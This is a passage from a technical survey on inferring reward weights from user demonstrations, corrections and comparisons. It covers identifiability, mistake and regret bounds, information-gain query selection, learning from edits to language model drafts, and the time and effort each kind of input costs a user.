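Missing later actions also make the computation harder. Chan and colleagues show that for linear models, finding parameters that fit a partial solution becomes a bilinear programme, in which some unknowns multiply each other. In *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs*, Buchheim and Duer (2025) show that for linear programmes in a standard form, an algorithm can efficiently determine whether suitable parameters exist when it has the complete solution. When it has only part of the solution,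 even with a single variable fixed, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

That result applies when the constraints can change as well as the objective. Buchheim and Duer find several cases that are easier when only the objective can change. A designer who needs two or five reward weights can also search over them directly, as Kraske and colleagues do. The more serious problem for such a designer is that the search may end in the wrong piece of the set.

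At the other extreme, the designer sees the user's whole policy. No later actions are unknown, so the rewards consistent with that policy again form a single convex cone, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) explains.

Most real records fall in between. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) defines two sets of rewards for them. The larger set contains every reward that fits the record for at least one possible behaviour in the states where nobody saw the expert act. The two separate pieces in the fork example belong to this set. The smaller set contains only the rewards that fit whatever the expert would do in those states. If at least one state is missing at every time step, the smaller set contains almost nothing except rewards that treat all actions as nearly equal, so an observer can be certain of very little. This result is for unrestricted rewards, and a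 short list of features would leave much less freedom.

### How many choices are enough

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) ask how many times a user has to correct a system before it stops making serious mistakes. The user has the same reward, unknown to the system, across a series of tasks, and each task adds a known reward. For example, a car might earn a task reward for parking, while the user's reward covers courtesy, such as not boxing in the cars next to it. The system proposes a plan for each task. If the plan falls short of the user's best plan by more than ε, the user demonstrates the best plan.

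Their algorithm encloses all the weights that are still possible in an ellipsoid, which is an oval in any number of dimensions, and plans with the weights at its centre. Each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid. The algorithm then fits the smallest possible new ellipsoid around the other half. With two features, this reduces the volume by at least 15% each time. The shrinking has to stop, because weights very close to the user's never cause a mistake as large as ε. With d features, the number of mistakes is therefore at most

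2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε).

With ε = 0.1, on a scale where the largest possible loss from a mistake is 2, the limit is 48 mistakes for two features and 269 for five. These limits hold even if an adversary picks the tasks. Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes proportional to d · log(1/ε), so no algorithm can avoid needing more corrections as features are added.

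The argument depends on planning from the centre of the consistent set. The smallest-change estimate lies on the edge of the set, where the next correction may remove only a small part of it. If the robot in the route example applied that method to all three choices, it would stop at a ratio of 1, at the edge of a set that runs from 1 to 3. The middle of the remaining directions is at a ratio of about 1.6, which is closer to the true value of 2.

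A limit on the number of mistakes also doesn't guarantee that the system finds the weights. If every task is the same, the system can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, even though most of the ambiguity about the weights remains, as with the three repeats of B over A.

A system needs far fewer demonstrations if it can design the tasks. Amin and colleagues build an artificial environment in which every state offers a choice between staying put and moving to a reference state. The system adjusts the known task reward to run a binary search on every state's reward at once. It needs about seven demonstrations to find each reward to within 0.01, however many states there are. The method requires a user who will show complete, error-free behaviour in an artificial world, so the result mainly indicates how much the choice of task can matter.

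Amin and colleagues also give a version for single trajectories, which is closer to how a dispatcher might correct a system. The user objects when one of the system's actions has a Q-value more than ε below the best, then acts for several steps from that state. If the user started from the beginning of the task instead, they might never reach the state where the system went wrong. Because a single trajectory depends partly on chance, the algorithm averages over a batch of corrections before it changes the weights. This increases the limit on the number of mistakes by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

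Research on online inverse linear optimisation measures the total size of the mistakes instead of counting them. As in the route example, the learner sees a set of options in each round and recommends one, and the user then shows their own choice. The regret is the total amount by which the recommendations score below the user's choices under the user's true weights.

Early upper bounds on regret grew with the number of rounds. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) gave a fast algorithm whose total regret is at most proportional to the number of features, d, however long it runs. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, September 2026) proved a bound that grows only as √d. But the constant multiplying √d is about two million, and Sakaue could not show that the algorithm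 runs in a reasonable time.

In *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (October 2026) solved both problems. Their algorithm's total regret is always below 13√d, where d is the number of features, if the weight vector and each option's feature vector have length at most 1. This bound is about 18 for two features and 29 for five, and one mistake can add up to 2 to the regret. No algorithm can guarantee less than √d. Suppose each round offers two options that differ in only one feature, and a different feature each time. Earlier choices then give no information about the next one, so the learner has to guess.

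Like the update rule that Losey and colleagues proposed for robot arms, the algorithm moves the weights in the direction of the difference between the user's choice and its own. But it takes shorter steps in directions where it has already learnt something. If the weights later move far from where they were when it shortened a step, it cancels the shortening.

A finite total error limits the number of large mistakes. With two features, for example, Gupta and colleagues' algorithm can make at most 180 mistakes larger than 0.1 each. Sakaue points out that his result does not guarantee a finite number of wrong recommendations, because the learner could keep making ever smaller errors.

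Sakaue assumes that the user always picks the best option. Gupta and colleagues assume only that the user's choice is at least as good as the recommendation under the user's own weights, and they measure regret against that choice. This weaker assumption suits a proposed action well, because a user who objects to an assignment may propose a better one without finding the best one.

The guarantees in both lines of research require the feature totals of the option that the user chose, at least on average. These totals are known for a complete route, but a first action's totals depend on what the user would do next. In the fork example, the first action alone wouldn't show whether to move the learner's weights towards less mud or less time. The guarantees therefore apply more directly to repeated choices between complete plans, or to corrections followed by several more steps, than to isolated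 first actions.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with n trajectories from a user who is only approximately rational, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, so halving the error takes four times as many trajectories. Their error measure does not count changes to the weights that would leave the user's behaviour the same, so it can approach zero while some of the weights remain unknown.

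### What one environment cannot reveal

Skalse and colleagues emphasise that several rewards may fit the data equally well, even when the data is infinite. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as the overall scale of the weights when the user always picks the best action, but other cases can cause mistakes later.

Suppose the routes in one valley also differ in steepness, and every muddy stretch is steep to the same degree. A user who avoids these stretches may dislike mud, slopes or both. Weights of 2 on mud and 0 on slopes lead to the same choices as 0 and 2, or 1 and 1, so more trips through the valley cannot distinguish them. If the robot moves to an area with dry hills and flat marshes, the three sets of weights lead to different routes.

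Amin and colleagues state that if a change to the weights alters the value of every possible plan by the same amount, behaviour in that environment can never reveal whether the change is there. The simplest case is a feature whose total is the same under every plan. The repair problem comes close to this case because the system and the dispatcher both send out two workers. The wages for that step cancel, so the proposal is evidence about wages only through what it implies for later steps. The estimate of 0.999 for one worker's wage weight therefore does not show that the dispatcher agrees with the system about wages.

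Behaviour can also leave a range of ratios open because there are too few options. If the terrain only ever offered the three choices in the route example, an error-free user's behaviour would never narrow m beyond the range 1 to 3. This does no harm in that terrain, where every value in the range gives the same decisions (apart from ties), but it could matter elsewhere.

A second environment can help if it makes different trade-offs possible. Larian and colleagues prove that if it allows differences between plans that the first cannot produce, feedback there would rule out weights that unlimited feedback in the first would leave. They then tested an algorithm that picks environments for their variety before it picks the feedback to give in them. In a six-by-six grid world, it needed demonstrations from an average of 4.3 environments, or corrections from 6.9. The resulting weights gave perfect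 decisions in held-out environments, and spreading the same amount of feedback at random gave worse results. However, the algorithm acts as a teacher who already knows the true weights, so the test shows how few environments can be enough but not how a designer who doesn't know the weights would find them.

For rewards that are not restricted to a list of features, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing a person in two environments determines the reward up to an added constant if actions affect what happens next in sufficiently different ways across the two. Watching the same person plan with two different discount factors can do the same. The constant itself cannot be recovered, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise finds one degree of freedom that observing policies can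 never remove. This remaining ambiguity usually doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no decision if the person cannot affect how long the task lasts.

A longer trajectory reduces ambiguity only if it takes the user into a situation with a different trade-off, so a designer with a fixed number of questions may learn less from ten more steps in a familiar situation than from one choice in a new one.

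### Indifference and inattention

A trajectory can also be ambiguous because of how the user produced it. Suppose someone demonstrates ten routes, and the amount of mud varies widely between them. They may not care about mud, or they may have been focused on time and forgotten about the mud. More demonstrations of the same kind will show the same variation, so they won't distinguish between these explanations.

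Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this with a version of the Boltzmann formula that has a separate β for each feature:

P(trajectory | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁f₁ + β₂w₂f₂ + … + βₖwₖfₖ).

Here fᵢ is the trajectory's total for feature i, and βᵢ is how reliably the user attended to that feature. βᵢ and wᵢ appear only as a product, so a user who cares a lot about a feature but rarely attends to it can produce the same trajectories as one who cares little but always attends to it. If βᵢ is zero, every value of wᵢ fits equally well.

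The method looks for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies across the demonstrations. A feature that the user controls carefully should vary little. Some features vary more than others anyway, so the program compares each variance with that in simulated behaviour that either pursued or ignored the feature. A language model also judges which features a person would probably care about. The robot then names the suspect feature, for example by saying it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

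Finally, the program fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations but uses different values of β for the two groups. These values represent high attention to the named feature and low attention to the rest in the new group, and the reverse in the original group. The earlier variation is then no longer strong evidence that the user is indifferent.

In one test, twelve people guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug across a table. They gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, distance from a person and distance from a laptop. Before the demonstrations, the robot gave no guidance, performed the motion it had learnt so far, or named the neglected feature. The researchers then measured the true reward of the trajectories that the learnt weights would select, normalised by the range of possible rewards.

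| What the robot did first | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Named the feature | +0.021 |
| Performed its learned motion | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

The differences between naming the feature and the other two conditions were statistically significant, but the program used separate β values only when the robot had named a feature. When Merker and colleagues fitted the same demonstrations without separate values, the change was −0.017, about the same as with no guidance. When they used separate values in all three conditions, naming the feature still did slightly better, but the differences were no longer significant.

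Nearly all of the measured gain depended on the reweighting. When the feature was named, people reported concentrating on it, and they controlled the other features more loosely. That shift alone didn't produce better weights. Its main value was to justify relying on the new demonstrations for that feature and discounting the old ones. The program cannot determine how much to discount them, and the researchers tuned the β values on simulated users.

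The gain is also small, at about 2% of the range. The gains were larger in simulations, where the simulated user completely ignored the neglected feature at first and then attended only to the feature the robot asked about. Even there, demonstrations that ignored the height above the table already led to good behaviour, because attending to the other three features happened to keep the arm low.

A single proposed action has the same ambiguity, but gives the designer no way to detect it. The user who proposed route B may care about mud twice as much as time, or may have looked only at the mud. Several trajectories at least show which features vary, so the robot has some basis for asking the user about one of them.

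The study did not test whether the method can recognise when a user is truly indifferent to a feature. The researchers told participants that all four objectives mattered and reminded them before each condition, and the robot always named the right feature. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether the feature matters. If the user says it doesn't, the robot would need no further demonstrations.

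## How much is learnt per question and per step

A user who answers only two or three queries leaves most of the ambiguity unresolved, so it matters how much the learner can learn from each one. The usual measure is expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer to a query reduces uncertainty about the reward weights. It depends on what the learner already knows, so a query that is informative at the start may add nothing later, as with the repeated choices between the same two routes.

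### Calculating expected information gain

The learner begins with a probability for each candidate set of weights. Entropy measures how widely these probabilities are spread. It is 0 if the learner is certain, 1 bit if two candidates are equally likely and 1.58 bits if three are. The expected information gain of a query q is

EIG(q) = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)],

where H(w) is the entropy before the query and the second term is the average entropy after it, across all the answers the user might give. An equivalent formula is easier to calculate:

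EIG(q) = E[log₂ P(answer | w, q) − log₂ P(answer | q)].

To estimate how much a question would teach about the weights, a program draws one candidate set of weights from the current probabilities and simulates a user's answer. It compares how probable that answer is under those weights with its average probability under all the candidates, and repeats this many times. An answer that is equally probable under every candidate adds nothing to the estimate.

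In the earlier dispatcher example, the weights for sites 1 and 2 may be (1, 1), (0.64, 1) or (0.2, 1), all equally likely at first, and β = 0.1. The table gives the expected gain from four ways of asking.

| What the designer asks for | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| The first action only | 0.52 |
| A trajectory: the first action and, after a split, which site to favour | 0.63 |
| The first action, plus a separate query about which site to favour after a split | 0.67 |
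| The first action, asked twice | 0.80 |

The first action removes about a third of the initial uncertainty, and continuing the trajectory removes another 0.11 bits. The separate queries do slightly better than the trajectory because they can cover the choice that follows a split, which a dispatcher who sends both workers to site 1 never reaches.

The high figure for asking twice comes from the Boltzmann formula, which treats each answer as an independent draw. A real dispatcher would probably remember the first answer and repeat it, so the second query would add no information.

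These figures are all averages, and a particular answer can leave the learner less certain than before. If the dispatcher splits the workers and then favours site 1, the entropy falls from 1.58 to 1.17 bits after the first action and rises to 1.32 after the second. The second action is still useful because it is evidence against the weights that had looked most likely.

### Choosing where to ask for one action

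With the corrections described so far, the user usually decides when to step in. An active learner instead selects a situation and queries the user for an action there. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) introduced this idea to the field in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner requests one action in the state where its prediction of the user's action is most uncertain.

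To find that state, the learner samples many possible rewards and works out how likely a user with each reward would be to take each action. For each action, it sorts these probabilities into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and calculates the entropy of the histogram. It then queries the state with the highest average entropy across its actions.

In one test, the user wanted to reach the point 0.15 on a line of 21 points from −1 to 1. The initial demonstration covered only three points at each end, so the target could be almost anywhere between −0.8 and 0.8. The learner asked about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, roughly halving the remaining interval each time, and then acted as the user would.

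The benefit of active learning depended on how much can be inferred about other states from one state. In a 15×15 grid where only the position of the goal was unknown, the active learner needed about a third as many answers as one that asked about random states. In a 10×10 grid where every cell had its own unknown reward, the active learner had no clear advantage. The repair problem is more like the first grid, since the same five weights apply in every situation.

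Being unsure how the user would act is different from being unsure what the system should do. Bajgar and colleagues show this with two states. In the first, one action is worth 1 and the other is worth either 5 or 7, so the learner knows which is better but not by how much. In the second, it doesn't know which of two actions is better. With β = 2, they calculate a higher entropy for the first state, so a learner that queries where entropy is highest would waste its query on a state where it already knows the best action.

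However, their calculation leaves out the bins. A user with β = 2 would choose the better action 99.97% of the time if it were worth 5 and even more often if it were worth 7. With ten bins, both probabilities fall into the top one, so the learner would correctly ask about the other state. With a less reliable user, at β = 0.25, the probabilities are 73% and 82%, which fall into different bins, so the learner asks about the wrong state.

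*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) describes a learner that asks about the states where its own policy risks the greatest loss. For each sampled reward, the learner calculates how much worse its policy would do from each state than the best possible policy. It then takes a high percentile of each state's losses, such as the 95th, known as the value at risk, and asks about the state where this is largest. It stops asking once the largest value at risk falls below a limit set by the designer. This limits lost performance, whereas a limit on entropy would have no obvious practical meaning.

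In one grid, any route from the right-hand side had to cross blue cells. An entropy-based learner asked about this area twice. The risk-based learner asked about it once, then asked about a place next to a yellow cell, because further answers about blue could not improve its route. Risk-based queries also reduced the policy's loss faster in 8×8 grids with 48 features.

Brown and colleagues also tested queries in which the user watches an eight-step trajectory and marks its good and bad parts. An earlier method that picks trajectories by information gain learnt more from each query than their risk-based method did. But it took 866 seconds to choose a trajectory, which is too long for a dispatcher to wait during a shift, while the risk-based method took 0.01 seconds.

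Value at risk can pick the less useful question, because the loss it counts from a state includes mistakes made later. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two successive choices, the first worth +2 or −2 and the second worth +10 or −10. The learner doesn't know which option is better in either case. The possible loss is greatest at the first choice, where both mistakes lie ahead, so the learner asks about that one. If the task is equally likely to start at either choice and γ is 0.9, this leaves an expected loss of 9.5, while asking about the second choice would leave an expected loss of 1.

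### One trajectory against several single actions

In the 2024 workshop paper *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues compared single actions and trajectories directly. Their learner picks the starting state with the highest expected information gain about the reward. A simulated user then gives either one action from that state or a trajectory that stops when the task ends or at a length limit.

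The experiments used two kinds of gridworld, in which an agent moves between the cells of a grid. In a 6×6 grid, the learner knew the rewards for the goal and for ordinary path cells, but not the penalties for water, mud and lava. In a 7×7 grid, every cell had its own random reward. The experiments used 10 random sets of rewards for the 6×6 grid and 16 for the 7×7 grid.

Choosing trajectories by expected information gain left less uncertainty about the reward and produced better policies than three other ways of choosing the starting state: picking it at random, picking the one with the most uncertain Q-values, and using an earlier rule based on how unpredictable the user's actions would be.

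In the 7×7 grid, the learner also learnt more from one trajectory than from one well-chosen action. But the trajectories averaged 8.8 steps, and the learner learnt more when it could ask for that many single actions instead.

When the learner asks for a trajectory, it chooses only the first state. The user's actions determine the rest, and may lead through states where the learner already knows what the user will do. When the learner asks for single actions, it can use each answer to decide which state to ask about next. Bajgar and colleagues describe the result for single actions as a kind of upper bound on how much can be learnt from a fixed number of steps. They conclude that the choice between the two depends largely on the resources each kind of query requires.

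In the 6×6 grid, the disadvantage of asking for only one action mostly disappeared. Nearly all the expected gain came from a few starting states, where a single action provided almost all the available information. With only three unknown penalties, most moves towards the goal are probably the same whatever the penalties are. The informative cells are those where the user must choose between, say, crossing mud and walking around it. In the 7×7 grid, later steps still provide information because each new cell has an unknown reward.

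The repair problem, with its five shared weights, resembles the 6×6 grid. This supports using single actions, but only when the system chooses the situation. In Kraske and colleagues' method, the dispatcher objects to whichever assignment looks wrong, which may not be an informative one. A designer could have the system follow the objection with one query it chooses, such as where the workers should go if sites 1 and 2 both had a fault and site 3 did not.

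### The trap

The bottom-left cell of the 6×6 grid is a "jail" that the agent can never leave. All five actions have the same result there, so a Boltzmann-rational user picks among them at random, which makes the user's actions as hard to predict as possible. The earlier rule for choosing trajectories selects starting states where the user's actions are hard to predict, so the learner requested every demonstration from the jail and learnt nothing.

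Each of those actions has an entropy of 2.3 bits, so a 15-step trajectory in the jail contains about 35 bits of unpredictability. The user has no real choice to make there, so the actions are equally probable whatever the reward weights are and reveal nothing about them. The two logarithms in the formula for expected information gain cancel, so the gain is zero however many steps the trajectory has.

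### A guarantee on the number of queries

In the later paper by Bajgar and colleagues, queries target the system's possible mistakes rather than the reward. The aim is a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

The PAC-EIG method compares the system's preferred action in each state with every alternative. It sorts the possible loss into three categories: none, less than ε(1 − γ), and at least that much. The limit includes the factor 1 − γ because small losses at every step can add up to ε over time. The learner then queries the state where it expects to gain the most information about these categories.

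The comparison has to be made action by action. For example, a safe action may be worth 0 and two others +50 and −100, but the learner doesn't know which of the two is which. It takes the safe action, which is certain to be worth 50 less than the best one. A learner that asked questions only to get information about the total loss would not ask here, because that loss is already known, even though one answer could gain it 50.

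The proof that PAC-EIG eventually succeeds has three steps:

1. If no policy yet meets the PAC condition, there is some state where the system may be making a serious mistake.
2. An answer about that state is expected to provide at least a certain minimum amount of information, because a user would act differently if the system's choice were wrong.
3. The initial uncertainty is finite, so dividing it by that minimum gives a limit on the expected number of queries.

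For |S| states and |A| actions, the limit is

4 ln(3) |A|³ (|A| − 1)⁴ |S|² / [δ (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²].

This limit is far too loose for planning. It is about 1.2 trillion queries for the 6×6 grid (36 states, five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1) with δ = 0.1, whereas the learner found the best policy there within 10 queries in the experiments. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the limit is tight. It is useful in practice because it shows that the learner cannot keep asking about a place like the jail forever.

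They describe this as the first guarantee of its kind for active learning from imperfect demonstrations. Melo and Lopes had already given a theoretical bound on the number of samples for a different active method in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013).

The limit for single actions also holds for trajectories. The information in a trajectory is the information in its first action plus whatever the later steps add, which cannot be negative on average. In the dispatcher example, the first action gives 0.52 bits and the later steps add 0.11 bits. The later steps may add nothing, for instance if the task ends after one action, so Bajgar and colleagues could not prove a better limit for trajectories without further assumptions.

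The tests covered 16 random instances of each of three gridworlds. In the 6×6 grid, where the queries were for trajectories, both PAC-EIG and a version that targets information about the reward found the best policy in all 16 instances, while the earlier trajectory rule again never left the jail.

In a 10×10 grid with only two starting states, where each query asked for a single action, the best method was a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states with more expected visits. By the 50th query it had no remaining loss and met the PAC condition with ε and δ both at 0.1. Without this weighting, PAC-EIG did about as well as the reward-based version and the method of Brown and colleagues. In an 8×8 grid where the task could start anywhere, information about the reward and information about mistakes were about equally useful, and the method of Brown and colleagues roughly matched both.

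In both papers, the simulated users followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, with a β the learner knew. The largest world had 100 cells. The results show how much a learner can gain when its model of the user is correct. Real users may be less informative.

### One demonstration against many comparisons

In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) inferred reward weights from real people in a larger setting. Their robot searches simulated houses for objects while balancing five objectives: finishing quickly, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects and staying safe. They trained one policy that takes the weights as an input, so adapting it to a new user requires only five new weights.

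Their program takes a demonstration and finds the weights under which this policy would most probably have taken the user's actions. In a second version, users watch two trajectories and pick the one they prefer. In a third, they compare two groups of trajectories, each group produced with its own set of weights. The table shows how similar the inferred weights were to weights that experts chose, where 1 means the ratios between the weights were identical.

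| User input | Trajectories made or watched | Similarity to expert weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 demonstration | 1 | 0.707 |
| 20 comparisons of single trajectories | 40 | 0.356 |
| 50 comparisons of single trajectories | 100 | 0.358 |
| 500 comparisons of single trajectories | 1,000 | 0.897 |
| 5 comparisons of groups of two | 20 | 0.689 |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 100 | 0.935 |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 100 | 0.862 |

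One demonstration gave better weights than 50 ordinary comparisons, partly because of how the program fitted the weights. Hwang and colleagues measured how concentrated the inferred weights were, and the score for ordinary comparisons was always 0.8. On a standard Gini index, that means one of the five objectives received all the weight. The program computed the best fit without a prior, and a few one-sided choices can push such a fit to an extreme, as three identical choices did in the route example. A prior that favoured moderate weights might have made the same 50 comparisons much more useful.

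The demonstration score of 0.707 is also less impressive than it looks. The scenarios gave priority to one or two objectives. If the experts had divided all the weight equally between two objectives, a guess of equal weights on all five would have scored 0.63. Demonstrations produced the most evenly spread weights of any input, which Hwang and colleagues suggest is because many similar sets of weights can lead to the same trajectory.

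The group comparisons show how much learning depends on the choice of query. Users saw 100 trajectories in both cases, but the similarity was 0.358 after 50 ordinary comparisons and 0.935 after 25 comparisons between groups of two. Two single trajectories can differ by chance, while the features shared within a group make it clearer what the user is choosing between.

Better weights did not always lead to noticeably better behaviour. When people judged which of two trajectories suited a scenario, they chose the intended one 55.6% of the time with weights learnt from one demonstration and 55.2% with weights learnt from 50 ordinary comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With weights learnt from 25 comparisons of groups of two, they chose it 65.0% of the time.

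### One edit against a history of edits

When someone corrects a language model's draft, the edit shows something about how they want the model to write. These preferences are described in words, such as "short sentences" or "bullet points", so the evidence about numerical weights is indirect. But researchers have compared learning from one edit with learning from several.

In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 played a user who edited 200 summaries or emails and wanted a different style for each type of document. After each edit, the assistant wrote down the preference that seemed to explain it. For a new document, it looked up the preferences it had recorded for the most similar earlier documents. The table shows total editing, in tokens (words or parts of words), with one of the two similarity measures they tried.

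| What the assistant used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| All past edits, whatever the document | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Preference from the most similar document | 33,926 | 10,781 |
| Preferences from the five most similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The user's true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Using one relevant edit worked nearly as well as using five. For summaries, using the whole history regardless of document type was worse than not learning at all. With the other similarity measure, using five documents reduced email editing by a further third, though results varied widely between the three runs. The assistant still needed a history to search, so the experiment doesn't show that one edit from a user is enough.

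Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, point out that the assistant's draft influences what the user writes. Someone who edits a formal draft may leave it more formal than they would have written it themselves. They therefore had simulated users write each text from scratch, making it a demonstration instead of a correction. With the method of Gao and colleagues, using the preferences from five earlier texts instead of one again made almost no difference.

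Most of the improvement came from learning more from each text. The program writes its own version using the preferences it has inferred, compares it with the user's version and revises the preferences, up to five times. This added 14.8 percentage points on a scale where 0% is no learning and 100% is knowing the true preferences. Checking the preferences against the user's other texts added only 1.7 points. But a model that saw the earlier texts did better on average than one that saw only the inferred preferences, so those preferences had left out something useful.

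*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) reports a simplified version of this research, repeated with both a simulated user and real people. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played the user, the assistant improved after a single edit but not measurably in the remaining 19 rounds. The human analysis covered 30 people who each revised up to 10 summaries. An assistant that used the last five edits as examples did not improve. One that kept a running list of preferences did improve, but only eight people used it, and they mostly cut sentences. Gröner and Chiou suspect fatigue and conclude that neither method provided a real benefit.

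The simulated users rewrote more heavily and more consistently than people did, which made their preferences easy to infer from one example. People often made only the smallest change needed. Some systems wait for stronger evidence. *Promptile* (2026), which suggests reusable pieces of earlier prompts, keeps a revised preference only after the user has rewritten it repeatedly. The simulated users in the gridworlds were also unusually easy to learn from, because they behaved according to the learner's model of them. A real dispatcher would probably have to answer more queries than the simulated users did.

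## What each kind of input costs the user

The number of queries does not fully measure the burden on the user, because a dispatcher can name a better assignment in seconds but may need minutes to plan several rounds. The user needs time to understand the situation and choose an action, and may have to wait while the program selects a query. The work can also be mentally or physically tiring. A user who has to step in when something goes wrong must keep watching even when everything goes well, and a query that arrives during other work interrupts it.

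### Why the cost per step varies

Suppose a user needs *u* seconds to understand a new situation and *a* seconds to choose each action. One action then takes *u* + *a* seconds, and a trajectory of *T* steps takes *u* + *Ta* seconds. In an invented example, a dispatcher might need 20 seconds to read a new set of fault reports and 5 seconds to choose an assignment. One action would take 25 seconds, and an eight-step trajectory would take 60 seconds, or 7.5 seconds per step. Driving takes even less time per step, because a minute of driving provides 600 steps if the program records ten per second.

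When the dispatcher objects to an assignment already on the screen, proposing a different action takes only the extra 5 seconds, because they have already read the reports. Answering a query about a situation the system has chosen takes the full 25. In this example, each answer to an active learning query therefore has to provide five times as much information to be worth the dispatcher's time.

Trajectories also lose their advantage if the user has to read new information at each step. In the repair problem, new reports arrive every round. If the dispatcher needs another 20 seconds to read them each time, eight steps take 200 seconds. A simulation could run the rounds back to back, but the dispatcher would still have to read the reports.

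Some users cannot provide a trajectory. A dispatcher may know that one worker should go to site 2 now without being able to plan the next seven rounds, and a passenger may know that a car is too close to the kerb without being able to drive.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that n₁ single-action queries teach as much as n_T trajectories, and that each costs the user c₁ and c_T respectively. Trajectories are cheaper overall when n_T c_T < n₁ c₁, or

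c_T / c₁ < n₁ / n_T.

A trajectory is worth collecting only if it takes the user less time than n₁/n_T single queries. If the learner gets as much from 12 single queries as from 4 trajectories, a trajectory has to take less time than 3 queries. The table applies this to the invented times above.

| Situation | One action | One 8-step trajectory | Total for 12 actions | Total for 4 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
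| New at first, then easy to follow | 25 s | 60 s | 300 s | 240 s |
| Already familiar | 5 s | 40 s | 60 s | 160 s |
| New reports at every step | 25 s | 200 s | 300 s | 800 s |

Trajectories are cheaper only in the first case, where the user reads once and then acts eight times.

Bajgar and colleagues' results put n₁/n_T between 1 and 8.8, the average trajectory length, in the 7×7 gridworld. In the 6×6 grid, where later steps added little, a trajectory would be worthwhile only if it took the user barely more effort than a single action.

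The ratio also changes as the learner improves. An early trajectory may provide as much information as three queries and a later one no more than one, so a designer would have to recalculate it. The effort each input takes can change too, since a tired user may take longer over the fiftieth answer than the first.

### How long people take to judge a clip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a program learnt a reward function from people's choices between two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to choose the better one. A whole task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

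Christiano and colleagues found that people took a while to work out what was going on in very short clips. With longer clips, the time people needed rose roughly linearly with length. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips in that linear range, so that people didn't spend most of their time working out what was happening. The program learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame.

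The simulated-robot experiments also tested single frames. People take only slightly longer to judge a short clip than a single frame, but the program would have needed many more comparisons to learn equally well from single frames. Clips were therefore clearly the better choice under the break-even rule. The timings came from people, but the single-frame test used 700 computer-generated answers per task, so it doesn't include any extra mistakes people might make when they see only one frame.

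This evidence favours short sequences over single moments, but a single frame is a poor substitute for a proposed action because it shows only a state, while a proposed action also reflects what the user expects it to lead to.

Comparisons also help when a user can recognise good behaviour but not produce it. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. To demonstrate a backflip, they would have had to control the robot's joints directly, which is very difficult with a body so unlike a human one.

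Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers take about five hours and cost a modest $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. An expert's time would cost more, and a dispatcher could hardly answer 5,000 queries during a shift.

### How demanding the work feels

Researchers often measure effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used it to compare two ways of teaching a robot to carry a mug. Twelve people chose between pairs of simulated trajectories. The researchers compared their ratings with those of twelve others who had guided a real arm by hand in the earlier study of neglected features.

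Physical demand averaged 3.8 for choosing and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for choosing and 24.2 for guiding, but the difference was not statistically significant. Excluding physical demand, the averages were 20.1 for choosing and 22.7 for guiding. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in mental effort. Merker and colleagues also noted that guiding the arm was not very demanding, perhaps because there was no time pressure. The physical saving would not apply to a dispatcher, who uses a screen either way.

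The 2026 comparison study also tested two ways to reduce the user's burden. Telling people which feature the robot was unsure about made the work feel significantly less demanding. Correcting the robot's starting estimate, so that it no longer relied on what earlier demonstrations implied about neglected features, did not change how demanding the queries felt, but it made each one more useful. In simulation, the learnt weights gave 13.0% better results than the standard method after five queries. In the break-even rule, the explanation reduces the effort per query and the better starting estimate reduces the number of queries.

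Demonstrating a task may be less mentally demanding than some other ways of teaching a system. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compared four ways of teaching in a user study with two types of task. Evaluating the system's behaviour was the most mentally demanding and the least usable, while showing it what to do and sorting examples into categories were the least demanding.

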